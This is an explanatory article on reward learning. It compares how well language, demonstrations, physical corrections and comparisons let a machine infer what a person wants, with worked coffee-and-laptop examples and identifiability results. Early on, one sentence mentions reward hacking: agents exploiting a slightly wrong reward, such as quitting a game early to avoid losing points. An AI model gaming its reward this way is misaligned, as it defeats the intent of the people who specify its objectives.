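# Language instructions, demonstrations and corrections compared as ways for machines to learn what people want

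## What is being compared, and how is success measured?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants from evidence the person supplies. The person may say something, perform the task, or change what the machine is already doing. Researchers treat language, demonstrations and corrections as evidence about the same hidden reward function, a rule that gives higher scores to behaviour the person likes better. The three can therefore be compared by how well a program can recover that function from each. The answer depends a good deal on what exactly the person says or does, and on what the experimenter counts as success.

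### One wish in four forms

In a stock robotics example, a robot arm carries a full cup of coffee across a table with a laptop in the way. The owner wants the coffee, but wants it kept well away from the laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) test this example with a simulated arm in *Asking Smarter Questions*, and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) opens with it.

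The owner could give an instruction, such as "Go round the left side of the table", which specifies an action. A description, such as "It's bad to be near the laptop", identifies which property of the behaviour matters and lets the robot choose the route. To demonstrate, the owner guides the arm by hand from start to finish along a path well clear of the laptop. To correct the robot, the owner lets the arm set off, sees it heading over the keyboard, and pushes it aside or calls out "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

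These four acts express the same wish, but each leaves out different information. The instruction no longer helps if somebody moves the laptop to the left. The description doesn't specify how far from the laptop is far enough. The demonstration shows a distance, but the same path may also happen to avoid a phone, and some of its wobbles come from the weight of the arm. The push shows that the new path is better than the old one, but shows little about the rest of the journey.

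To compare such acts, researchers need some vocabulary. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, such as one complete movement of the arm. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation, and following it produces a trajectory. Features are measurable properties of a trajectory. For the coffee task Merker and colleagues use horizontal distance to the laptop, height above the table, horizontal distance to the person, and how upright the cup stays. Weights are numbers that say how much each feature matters. The usual reward function multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

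R = w·φ

where φ is the list of features and w the list of weights.

Suppose there are only two features, closeness to the laptop and length of path. The direct path has a closeness of 2 and a length of 1, and the detour has a closeness of 0 and a length of 2. With weights of −3 on closeness and −1 on length, the direct path totals −7 and the detour −2, so the robot should take the detour. If the owner cares little about the laptop and the closeness weight is only −0.2, the direct path totals −1.4 and is the better choice. Any penalty on closeness above 0.5 produces the detour, so someone who sees only the detour cannot tell whether the owner has a mild dislike of spills or a strong fear of them.

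Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. The same inference can use instructions and physical corrections, given a model of how likely a person would be to give each one if they had a particular reward function in mind.

The linear form is a simplification. It assumes somebody has listed the right features, and much recent work uses neural networks instead. Experimenters still use it, probably because they can read off the weights and check them.

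Asking the owner to write the weights down has two problems. First, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that success is hard to define and measure in many settings, and that a program that maximises a slightly wrong rule tends to exploit the error. Their examples include agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Second, people who try to write the weights disagree. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants tuned by hand the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and ended with widely different weights on distance, tilt, crashes and safe landings, although they all had the same task.

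Demonstrations and corrections are fairly easy to tell apart when people physically handle a robot. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) defines a demonstration as guiding the arm through the whole task, and a correction as pushing, pulling or twisting it to fix part of the motion. Kaufmann and colleagues further distinguish changing a finished trajectory from intervening while the machine acts. After an intervention, the learner can only estimate what the machine would have done next.

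### What "language" means in these studies

Language varies more in form than the other channels. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) paired people in an online game. One player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes, and the other, who could see what the shapes were worth, sent chat messages between rounds. The researchers sorted the messages into three forms. Evaluative feedback praises or blames what the learner has just done ("Keep it up excellent"). Imperative feedback names an action the learner should have taken ("Top left would have been better"). Descriptive feedback is about the shapes' features, such as colour ("I think Yellow is bad").

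An automatic classifier found evaluative messages in 63% of rounds, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in only 6%. These shares are specific to that game, where each level offered 124 possible collections of objects and saying that yellow is bad was much easier than spelling out the best collection. One would expect more imperative messages in a task with few options, such as choosing between two routes round a kitchen table.

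A spoken correction differs from these forms in its timing, and it can contain any of them. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, separate guidance, which concerns future actions, from feedback, which concerns past ones. In their scheme, corrective feedback implies that the action was wrong and supplies the right one. They complain that the field has no agreed terms, and that "advice" has covered instructions, explanations, praise and demonstrations.

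A result about "language" may cover only commands or only praise, and may not hold for descriptions. Different systems can also take different evidence from the same sentence. The method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* uses a spoken correction to decide which features belong in the reward, and learns their weights from demonstrations. The correction "Stay even further away from the laptop" clearly contains information about how much weight to give that distance, but the method discards it.

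### Measures of success

The most direct test of a learner compares its weights with the true ones. Researchers often use alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, which is 1 when they point the same way; others use the mean squared error. Regret measures something else, the true reward lost by acting on the learned weights:

Regret = R(best trajectory under the true weights) − R(best trajectory under the learned weights)

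with the true weights scoring both trajectories. In the coffee example, with true weights of −3 and −1, a learner that puts the first weight at −0.6 is wrong by a factor of five and has no regret at all, because it still takes the detour. At −0.2 it goes straight over the laptop and loses 5 points. Some studies rescale the same quantity so that 1 stands for the best possible behaviour and 0 for the worst, and call it normalized reward.

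Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, give a small example of how the two measures can give different results. A vehicle with a limited turning circle drives to a destination, and its user cares equally about a short path and a smooth ride. Two estimates of the user's weights are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions.

| Weights (short path, smooth ride) | Alignment | Regret, first destination | Regret, second destination |
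|---|---|---|---|
| True: 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate A: 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Estimate B: 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

A and B have the same alignment, but A has lower regret for the first destination and B has lower regret for the second. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that, in general, the loss of reward has no upper limit whenever alignment is below 1, and that a near-perfect score on a training task guarantees nothing about the score on a new one.

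Those are worst cases. In simulations with random weights, reward on one task did correlate with reward on another, with average correlations of 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks, while alignment only weakly predicted the reward earned. Wilde and Alonso-Mora treated the random weights as estimates, so no learning took place, and a working learner's errors would presumably be smaller and less scattered. Still, a study that reports regret only on the task used for teaching omits what most owners care about, which is how well the machine performs when its surroundings change.

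Correlation with the true reward falls between the two kinds of measure, since it compares scores rather than weights. *CRED* (2026), a method that learns from people's choices between trajectories, reached a median correlation of 0.97 on a tabletop task, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods. The weakness of correlation over many trajectories is that it counts mediocre ones too, while the robot performs only the one it ranks highest. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) defines a related but more careful measure, a distance that ignores differences between two reward functions that cannot affect which behaviour is best. A small distance from the true reward predicts low regret, and computing the distance doesn't require training a policy.

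Judging a learned reward by the policy trained on it can also mislead. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) show that a learned reward can appear to work well with the policy trained alongside it, yet fail to train a new one from scratch.

When the learner is a human, experimenters can't read off the weights, so they give a knowledge test that asks, for instance, which of two objects is worth more. Such a test covers only what the examiner thought to ask, and a learner may pass it and still act badly under time pressure. A program can be tested similarly by having it predict choices that the person made but the program never saw. This test doesn't require knowing the true weights, so it works with real users. However, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) warn in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* that the resulting score means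 little by itself and that noise distorts it, because a wrong prediction hardly lowers the score when a user's answers are erratic.

Another measure is whether users like the result. Wilde and colleagues asked them in two studies, in which 18 and 14 people taught a robot to serve a drink, either by choosing between two trajectories or by moving a slider to show how much they preferred one. The slider led to clearly better predictions of later answers. Users' ratings of the final behaviour did not differ significantly, and users found plain choices easier. Perhaps the task was too simple for better weights to show in the behaviour, which is roughly Wilde and colleagues' explanation.

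Judging success by the user's verdict has a deeper problem when the program also learned from user approval. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that failures in training and evaluation then go together. A person who cannot see that the cup is tilting will approve the error during training and again during evaluation.

### Where the true objective comes from

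Weight error, correlation and regret all require the experimenter to know the true reward. With a simulated teacher, the experimenter knows the reward because they wrote it. With human teachers, the experimenter usually assigns one. Sumers and colleagues gave each teacher a scheme in which colour showed whether an object was good or bad and shape showed by how much. Merker and colleagues told participants to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person, then showed them three trajectories that did so. *CRED* told people that driving over grass might waste energy. In the 12-person study in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, participants saw the robot's trajectory next to the ideal one and typed remarks to make the robot's match the ideal.

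Such experiments test how well a teacher can convey an objective that is already clear to them. That is a fair thing to test, and probably the only way to get a clean measurement. But how experimenters assign the objective may bias a comparison between channels. A participant who has just read "stay away from the laptop" can repeat the sentence, and one who has just watched the ideal path can copy it as a demonstration.

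The assigned preferences also tend to be sensible. A language model would guess without being told that coffee should be kept away from electronics, for example, and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that its reliance on such common sense fails when preferences are personal or counterintuitive.

Outside the laboratory, people may be unable to tell by introspection what they want from a task that involves other people, as *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* notes. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) go further in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, saying that a true reward function might not exist when the task is a matter of taste and that taste is inconsistent.

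People can disagree with even an official "true" reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of clips of simulated behaviour, with each clip's score displayed above it. In some pairs, most of them preferred the lower-scoring clip because the other looked clumsy or indirect. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) concludes that reward learning is useful precisely where nobody can write down the true reward, so closeness to a known reward is weak evidence of accuracy in real use.

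### The usual baseline

Many studies include comparisons as a baseline, where the program shows two trajectories and the person picks the better one. Comparisons are so common in training language models that, according to Metz and colleagues, people often use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean learning from comparisons alone. The person doesn't need to be able to perform the task or describe it. But each answer provides at most one bit of information, so the program has to choose its questions well.

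Part of the effort that comparisons save is physical. Merker and colleagues compared workload ratings from two groups of 12 people. One group answered comparisons, and the other, from an earlier study, guided a robot arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the comparisons and 31.7 for the demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for the comparisons and 24.2 for the demonstrations, a difference that could easily be chance with groups this small.

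## How can words, demonstrations and corrections be evidence about the same reward?

A reward function scores trajectories, but people also give feedback that isn't a trajectory, such as a sentence, or a push that lasts a second or so and touches one point of a movement. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, handle this by treating every act of feedback as a choice among several things the person could have done. A learner can then calculate how likely that choice would be if the person wanted one thing, and how likely if they wanted another. These probabilities put sentences, demonstrations and pushes on one scale.

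### The choice model

The learner needs a choice set, meaning the options it assumes the person chose from, and a grounding, which links each option to a trajectory or range of trajectories. For example, someone watching a robot can press its off switch or leave the switch alone. Pressing it stands for the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone stands for the whole planned path. If the person presses the switch, the learner concludes that they probably prefer the halted path to the completed one.

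The model then assumes that people tend to choose options with a higher reward, but not always:

P(choice | reward function) = exp(β × reward of the chosen option) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. An option's reward is the reward of the trajectory it stands for, or the average reward if it stands for several. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, they choose at random, and as β grows, they become almost certain to pick the best option. With β = 1, an option with a reward one point higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and one with a reward two points higher is 7.4 times as likely.

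The learner starts with some belief about which reward functions are plausible and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(reward function | choice) ∝ P(choice | reward function) × P(reward function)

It does this for every candidate reward function and rescales the results so they add up to one. With many candidates and many options, the sums become too large to compute exactly. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAVRL* that the choice model alone doesn't provide a method that works at scale, and they train neural networks to approximate the update.

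### Choice sets and groundings for each channel

| Act | Choice set | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Push | Every push the person could have given at that moment | The robot's trajectory, bent to pass through the new point |
| Sentence | Every sentence that suits the task | All trajectories consistent with the sentence, each equally likely |
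| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |

Jeon and colleagues make these choices. For a demonstration, the grounding is trivial and the choice set is enormous. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead treat each step of a demonstration as a separate choice among the actions available at that point. They score each action by the total reward the person could still collect after taking it.

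A push needs more work, because the learner sees what the person wanted at one moment and has to guess the rest. Traditionally, robots treated a push as a disturbance: the arm gave way and then returned to its old path. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), instead assumed that the person had a whole trajectory in mind, and estimated it by bending the planned one. In the version that Jeon and colleagues use, the learner considers all trajectories that keep the same start and end and pass through the new point at the moment of the push. It picks the one closest to the original plan. In symbols,

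intended trajectory = planned trajectory + A⁻¹ × push

where the matrix A defines what "closest" means, and small adjustments keep the two ends in place.

Suppose the plan has five points and the person moves the middle one 10 cm to the side. If closeness is measured by the sum of squared distances between old and new points, the closest new plan moves only that point, with sideways shifts of 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 cm. The arm would jerk out and back, which probably nobody wants. If closeness is measured by how little the velocities change, the shifts are 0, 5, 10, 5 and 0 cm, and the arm swings out gradually. Bajcsy and colleagues used a measure based on acceleration.

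In *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, Zhang and Dragan (2018) compared several such measures in simulated scenes. Spreading the push widely along the path worked better when there were few objects in the scene. It worked worse in cluttered scenes because it also moved other parts of the path towards or away from objects unrelated to the correction, and the robot changed its weights for those objects too.

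The hard part of interpreting a sentence is working out which trajectories fit it. "Avoid the rug" stands for every route that stays off the rug, and the sentence's reward is the average over those routes. Assuming that they are all equally likely is crude. A referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), objected in the published reviews that a remark such as "prefer to avoid water" should weight the routes as well as filter them. The paper, by Jeon and colleagues, does allow for other distributions.

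The choice set also matters for language, where it consists of the sentences the speaker could have said. A robot that stands still is obeying "Do not go into the water", but somebody who wanted it to stand still would have said so. A learner that considers what the speaker could have said but didn't is called a pragmatic listener.

The modeller chooses each of these settings. Larian and colleagues model a correction as a choice between only two trajectories, the robot's and the corrected one, which makes it mathematically the same as a comparison. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), a correction is any change to the whole trajectory, and a description attaches a score to a situation and an action. Researchers who say they use the same framework may therefore draw different amounts of information from the same correction.

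### The coffee and the laptop, worked through

Suppose a robot can carry coffee by a short, middle or wide route, and its owner is either person A or person B. Person A wants a short route but subtracts 4 points if it crosses a laptop. Person B cares only about the route's length.

| Route | Length | Crosses the laptop | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | Yes | −6 | −2 |
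| Middle | 3 | No | −3 | −3 |
| Wide | 5 | No | −5 | −5 |

The robot begins with even odds on A and B, and β is 1. First, the owner demonstrates the middle route. For A, the exponentials of the three rewards are 0.002, 0.050 and 0.007, so A would choose the middle route with probability 0.050 ÷ 0.059, or 0.84. For B, they are 0.135, 0.050 and 0.007, so B would choose it with probability 0.26. The robot's belief that the owner is A rises to 0.84 ÷ (0.84 + 0.26), about 0.76.

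Now suppose the robot sets off on the short route and the owner pushes it onto the middle one, when the owner's only other option was to leave it alone. The probability of a push is 0.95 under A and 0.27 under B, so belief in A becomes 0.78.

Finally, suppose the owner says "Keep off the laptop", which means taking either the middle or the wide route, chosen at random. The average reward is −4 for both A and B. If the owner could instead have said "Take the shortest way", which is worth −6 to A and −2 to B, A would choose the warning with probability 0.88 and B with probability 0.12. The probability that the owner is A is then 0.88.

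It would be easy to conclude that language is the best channel here. But the option the owner chose has the same reward for A as for B in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them. All the evidence comes from what the owner turned down, which in each case includes the short route over the laptop. A demonstration of the wide route, five units long and rather pointless, would also have given 0.76. Since the modeller usually supplies the list of rejected options, small changes to it alter the ranking, as do changes to the grounding and to β:

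| What the owner does | Assumed alternatives | β | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the middle route | The short and wide routes | 1 | 0.76 |
| Pushes the robot from short to middle | Leaving it alone | 1 | 0.78 |
| Says "Keep off the laptop" | "Take the shortest way" | 1 | 0.88 |
| Says the same | The same | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Says the same | Saying nothing, which allows any route | 1 | 0.66 |
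| Says the same | "Take the shortest way" or "Take the middle way" | 1 | 0.74 |
| Says the same, and the robot takes it to mean the middle route | "Take the shortest way" | 1 | 0.78 |

The drop to β = 0.3, which might represent an owner who speaks loosely, is enough to move language from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Giving the owner one more sentence to choose from also puts language last. If the robot assumes that nobody wants cold coffee and so takes the warning to mean the middle route, the sentence provides exactly as much evidence as the push, because the model now treats them as the same choice.

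β deserves particular suspicion, since it may differ between channels as well as between people. Yet standard methods treat it as one fixed number for the overall noise in human feedback, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). Kaufmann and colleagues cite a finding that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when the teacher is highly rational, and that comparisons are the better choice when the teacher is less so. A wrong value of β can do damage of its own.

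### Why exponential, and when it goes wrong

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential rule by assuming that the average reward of people's choices falls short of the best possible by some fixed amount. Many patterns of choice fit this assumption. The exponential rule is the one with maximum entropy, meaning it assumes nothing else about the person. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the same rule by requiring choices to be consistent. Better options must be more likely, and the odds between two options must depend only on the difference in their values, whatever other options are available. Suppose tea is one point better than coffee and coffee is one point better than water. The odds of tea over water must equal the odds of tea over coffee multiplied by the odds of coffee over water. So every extra point multiplies the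 odds by the same factor, and only an exponential function does that. Pitis offers this as a rule for how an artificial agent should choose, and doesn't claim that people obey it.

The requirement fails when some options are nearly copies of each other, as trajectories usually are. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this online with 80 people. One group chose between two equally long routes round an obstacle, ignoring a third that ran straight through it, and 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same map with two more routes on the right, much like the one already there. The exponential rule predicts that the share going left would fall to 23%, because three of the four good routes now go right, but 41% went left. Although the sample was small, the difference from the prediction was statistically significant.

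The same thing can happen in the coffee example. If the modeller lists three versions of the middle route, a few millimetres apart, the owner's demonstration of one of them gives 0.65 for A instead of 0.76, although nothing about the owner has changed. Bobu and colleagues propose giving a trajectory less weight the more others resemble it, and this predicted the choices in their experiment better.

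Another NeurIPS referee asked how well the exponential rule fits real choices, since all the inference depends on it. The experiment by Bobu and colleagues suggests that the rule can fit choices between whole trajectories poorly unless the modeller accounts for trajectories that are nearly identical.

### More information, more ways to be wrong

With a comparison, the experimenter knows the choice set because the program showed the person both options. For the other channels, the set is usually implicit, because nobody lists the trajectories the owner might have demonstrated or the sentences they might have said. Jeon and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. The learner benefits because the person has searched through far more options than anyone could show them, but the learner may be wrong about what those options were.

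The calculation above barely reflects this advantage of demonstrations, because A and B both dislike long routes. Suppose we replace B with person C, who dislikes crossing the laptop as much as A does but doesn't care about length. Starting again from even odds, a demonstration of the middle route raises belief in A to 0.63, because C would be equally likely to take the wide route. The push leaves belief in A at 0.49, and the sentence leaves it at 0.47. Only the demonstration involved choosing the middle route over the wide one, so only it shows that length matters.

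A learner can misread a person's choice if it assumes they considered options that they never did. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes they also saw the cheaper, larger packet concludes that they like flashy wrapping and paying more. A robot can make the same mistake about a demonstrator who lacks the skill to take a better route.

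Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on grids with patches of lava. They measured how much more reward the robot lost than a learner that knew the person's real options. In most runs the error did not change the robot's behaviour. The large losses came when the best route was one that only the robot thought possible, and the person also had options missing from the robot's list. The average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list covered everything the person could do. A few disastrous runs account for much of the 2.06 average.

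In one such case, the simulated person could choose between only two routes, both bad, and chose the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked lava and long journeys, when in fact the person disliked both.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming too many options. This is sensible, but a longer list of trajectories tends to contain more near-copies, which distort the exponential rule. It is also harder to compute with, so Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) abandon the full list in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*. They assume only that a demonstration is better than the trajectories the machine itself has produced. Their method doesn't need a model of what else the person might have done, but it also can't learn from those alternatives.

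### The choice of channel as evidence

An owner who can push the robot, speak to it or switch it off first chooses which of these channels to use for feedback. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice and apply the same model to it. The owner picks a channel with a probability proportional to exp(β₀ × the average reward they would get by using it), and then picks an option within that channel. The parameter β₀ measures how good they are at choosing the right channel.

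Suppose the owner in the coffee example can choose to push or speak, with the original options and every β at 1. If A is true, the owner can expect an average reward of −3.1 from pushing and −4.2 from speaking, because a robot that hears only "Keep off the laptop" may take the wide route. The owner therefore pushes with probability 0.75. If B is true, the expected rewards are about −2.3 and −2.2, and the owner pushes about half the time. When the robot accounts for this choice, its belief in A after a push rises from 0.78 to 0.84, and its belief in A after the sentence falls from 0.88 to 0.78. The same push is now stronger evidence for A than the same sentence, whereas before it was weaker.

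Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulation. A robot crosses a grid towards a goal, with lava in the way, and a simulated person can either correct its path or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction leads through lava, so it is better to switch the robot off. A learner that took account of the meta-choice, the person's choice between correcting the robot and switching it off, became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the feedback itself. In the other layout, a correction works, and the first learner could also infer that reaching the goal matters, because the person corrected the robot when they could have switched it off.

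In both layouts, the extra inference reduced regret in new environments, and the advantage grew with β₀. However, the simulated person followed the same model that the learner assumed, and the test included no language or demonstrations.

Real owners may pick a channel for reasons unrelated to the reward, such as having their hands full. A third NeurIPS referee complained that the framework ignores the burden of giving feedback. The model can include a penalty for that burden, and Bajcsy and colleagues had already subtracted one for effort in their model of pushes. But the modeller then has to know how much each person minds the effort.

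Jeon and colleagues also tested the effect of giving the learner the wrong β₀, averaging over 50 randomly drawn reward functions. If the person chose channels with at least moderate skill, the wrong value did little harm to the learner's beliefs. If the person chose at random and the learner assumed otherwise, its beliefs were very inaccurate and regret was high. The researchers recommend ignoring the meta-choice when people are poor at choosing a channel.

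## How far can each channel narrow down the reward in principle?

If the teacher never makes a mistake, β in the choice model is infinite, and whatever the teacher chose must be at least as good as every option they passed over. Each piece of feedback therefore rules out the reward weights that contradict it. The weights that remain show the most a machine could learn from a channel.

### Cuts through the space of weights

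If trajectory a is at least as good as trajectory b, the weights must satisfy

w·(φₐ − φ_b) ≥ 0

In the first coffee example, the direct path had a closeness to the laptop of 2 and a length of 1, and the detour had 0 and 2. Someone who prefers the detour must have weights for which −2 × (closeness weight) + 1 × (length weight) is at least zero. If we plot one weight on each axis, the boundary of this inequality is a straight line through the origin, and only the weights on one side of it satisfy the inequality. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes nobody's choices, so we only need to consider a disc of radius 1. The weights that satisfy several such inequalities form a wedge of the disc, called the feasible region, and its share of the disc measures the remaining ambiguity. With three or more features, the disc becomes a ball and the area becomes a volume.

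We can add a wide detour with a closeness of 0 and a length of 4. With the same true weights of −3 and −1, it totals −4, which is between the totals for the ordinary detour and the direct path.

| Feedback from a faultless teacher | Inequalities | Share of the disc left |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison: detour over direct path | 1 | 50% |
| Demonstration of the detour | 2 | 18% |
| All three possible comparisons | 3 | 9% |

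The demonstration narrows down the reward more than the single comparison does because the person rejected two routes instead of one. The three comparisons together narrow it down further because one of them shows that even the wide detour is better than crossing the laptop, which the demonstration doesn't show.

The extra narrowing makes no difference in this scene, because all the weights consistent with the demonstration send the robot on the detour. But if someone moves a chair and lengthens the detour from 2 to 3, 29% of those weights send the robot over the laptop, while none of the weights consistent with the three comparisons do.

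### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even a complete record of perfect behaviour is consistent with many reward functions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make an observed policy optimal and found a large set. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, under which no behaviour is better than any other. Ng and Russell suggested breaking ties by choosing a reward that makes the observed policy stand out as much as possible from the alternatives, but this adds no evidence about which reward is correct.

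Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations lead to the same behaviour everywhere as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the units and the starting point differ. They contrast this with an agent that always takes the shortest path to cell x on a grid. The agent may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward at cell y, which is on the way. An observer can't tell which from that grid alone, but could find out by rearranging the walls and watching again.

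How much a demonstration reveals also depends on where it starts. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) gives an example with six cells, one grey and the rest white. From one starting cell, the teacher can avoid the grey cell without taking a longer route, so the learner concludes only that grey is no better than white. From the top right corner, the teacher has to take a longer route to avoid it, and this demonstration reveals as much as the teacher's entire policy would.

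A teacher who makes errors in a predictable way can reveal more about the reward than a faultless one. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) calculated what stays undetermined after unlimited data. If people make errors in exactly the way the exponential rule predicts, unlimited comparisons between pieces of trajectory fix the reward of every possible step. Faultless comparisons reveal only the order of the pieces, so they leave at least the scale of the reward undetermined. Faultless demonstrations also leave more undetermined than demonstrations with errors that follow the rule.

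In the coffee example with β = 1, an owner with weights of −3 and −1 picks the detour over the direct path 99% of the time. With weights of −0.6 and −1, the owner picks it 55% of the time. An owner who made no errors would pick it every time in both cases, so only the errors reveal the difference in weights. The advantage of errors is mostly theoretical because it requires asking the same question repeatedly, knowing β, and having a teacher whose errors follow the formula. Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations rarely fit such assumptions.

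### Five queries and unlimited queries

Larian and colleagues used the feasible region to rank four channels: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. On a small grid with white and grey cells, they drew five random pieces of feedback from one channel at a time. Demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. A demonstration counts as a separate choice in every cell it passes through, so it cuts the region many times, while a comparison, correction or stop cuts it only once.

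They then varied the number of queries from 1 to 20, with 100 random draws for each setting. A single demonstration left only a narrow wedge of possible rewards. Comparisons caught up slowly and came close to demonstrations at 15 queries or more. Corrections and stops levelled off with much larger regions, because each new cut ran in nearly the same direction as earlier ones. The order of the four channels was the same for every number of queries.

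With unlimited queries, the order becomes comparisons, corrections, demonstrations, stops. Larian and colleagues prove three propositions about this, each of which sets comparisons against one other channel:

- Demonstrations show that the best trajectory beats others with the same starting point, but never rank two inferior trajectories. Comparisons can rank any two.
- A correction compares two trajectories that start in the same place. Comparisons can also rank trajectories with different starting points.
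- A stop compares a trajectory with a version of itself cut short, so it concerns only the features met along that one path. A comparison can bring in features from elsewhere.

The model treats the other three channels as restricted kinds of comparison, so a teacher who can compare anything with anything, without penalty, can reveal whatever those channels reveal. The result is therefore nearly true by definition, but it is still useful for showing how much each restriction limits what a teacher can reveal.

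The propositions assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the teacher makes no errors. The second assumption matters because a single wrong answer can permanently rule out the true weights. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) relaxes it by loosening the inequalities for each of several imperfect demonstrators and keeping the rewards that satisfy them all. The ranking also assumes away limited skill, which is a separate problem.

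Comparisons are strictly better than another channel only if the environment also allows some ranking that the other channel doesn't already imply. They can be strictly better than corrections only if there are at least two starting points. All three coffee routes start in the same place, so unlimited corrections would leave 9% of the disc, the same share that comparisons leave.

The propositions don't rank the other three channels against each other. The definitions imply that corrections do at least as well as demonstrations, since a teacher could correct every inferior route to the best one and so supply every inequality that a demonstration contains. But the claim that demonstrations do better than stops is based on a picture of the regions in one gridworld.

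Corrections might also do better when there is little feedback if the learner treats each one as a choice among all possible pushes, as Jeon and colleagues do. A faultless push then rules out every reward under which another push would have been better. In their example of a robot crossing a room with a rug, a correction rules out nearly as much as a demonstration, except about the weight on reaching the goal, because every corrected path ends there.

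How soon comparisons overtake demonstrations depends on how the queries are chosen. Jeon and colleagues simulated error-free demonstrations and comparisons on grids of coloured cells with three unknown weights, averaging over 50 true rewards. Demonstrations narrowed the region quickly and then stalled, and comparisons overtook them within ten queries. In Larian and colleagues' experiment, comparisons were still slightly behind after twenty queries, probably because the queries were drawn at random, whereas Jeon and colleagues' program chose each one to remove as much of the region as possible.

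### One environment may not be enough

Larian and colleagues prove that feedback from a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous, however much the teacher gives. Feedback compares trajectories, so it reveals a feature's weight in the reward only if some trajectories differ in that feature. In a room without a laptop, for example, every path scores zero on closeness to a laptop, so the learner can change that weight by any amount without contradicting the teacher's feedback. In a room with a laptop, a large enough error in the weight will make the learner rank two paths wrongly.

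The theorem also covers combinations of features. If every route that is one metre longer also passes one metre closer to the wall, no amount of feedback in that room can separate the weight on length from the weight on distance to the wall.

They illustrate this with two small grids that have the same white and grey cells and the same true weights but different layouts. The feasible region from the first grid lies inside the region from the second, so a learner taught in the first grid acts correctly in both, but one taught only in the second may fail in the first. These regions come from optimal demonstrations alone, and comparisons might have narrowed them further. The size of the region also varied across 200 random layouts. Some left only a thin wedge, while others, typically those with more grey cells, left a large region.

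In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) examine how many environments are needed to determine the reward. They consider a demonstrator who acts somewhat randomly in a known way. In one environment with n situations and k actions in each, there are n × k unknown rewards. The demonstrator's policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to one, which leaves one unknown per situation. For 100 situations and four actions, the learner has 300 equations for 400 unknowns.

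Cao and colleagues prove that a second, sufficiently different environment removes the ambiguity, except for a constant added to every reward. Watching the same person under a different discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one, does the same. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition for two environments to be different enough.

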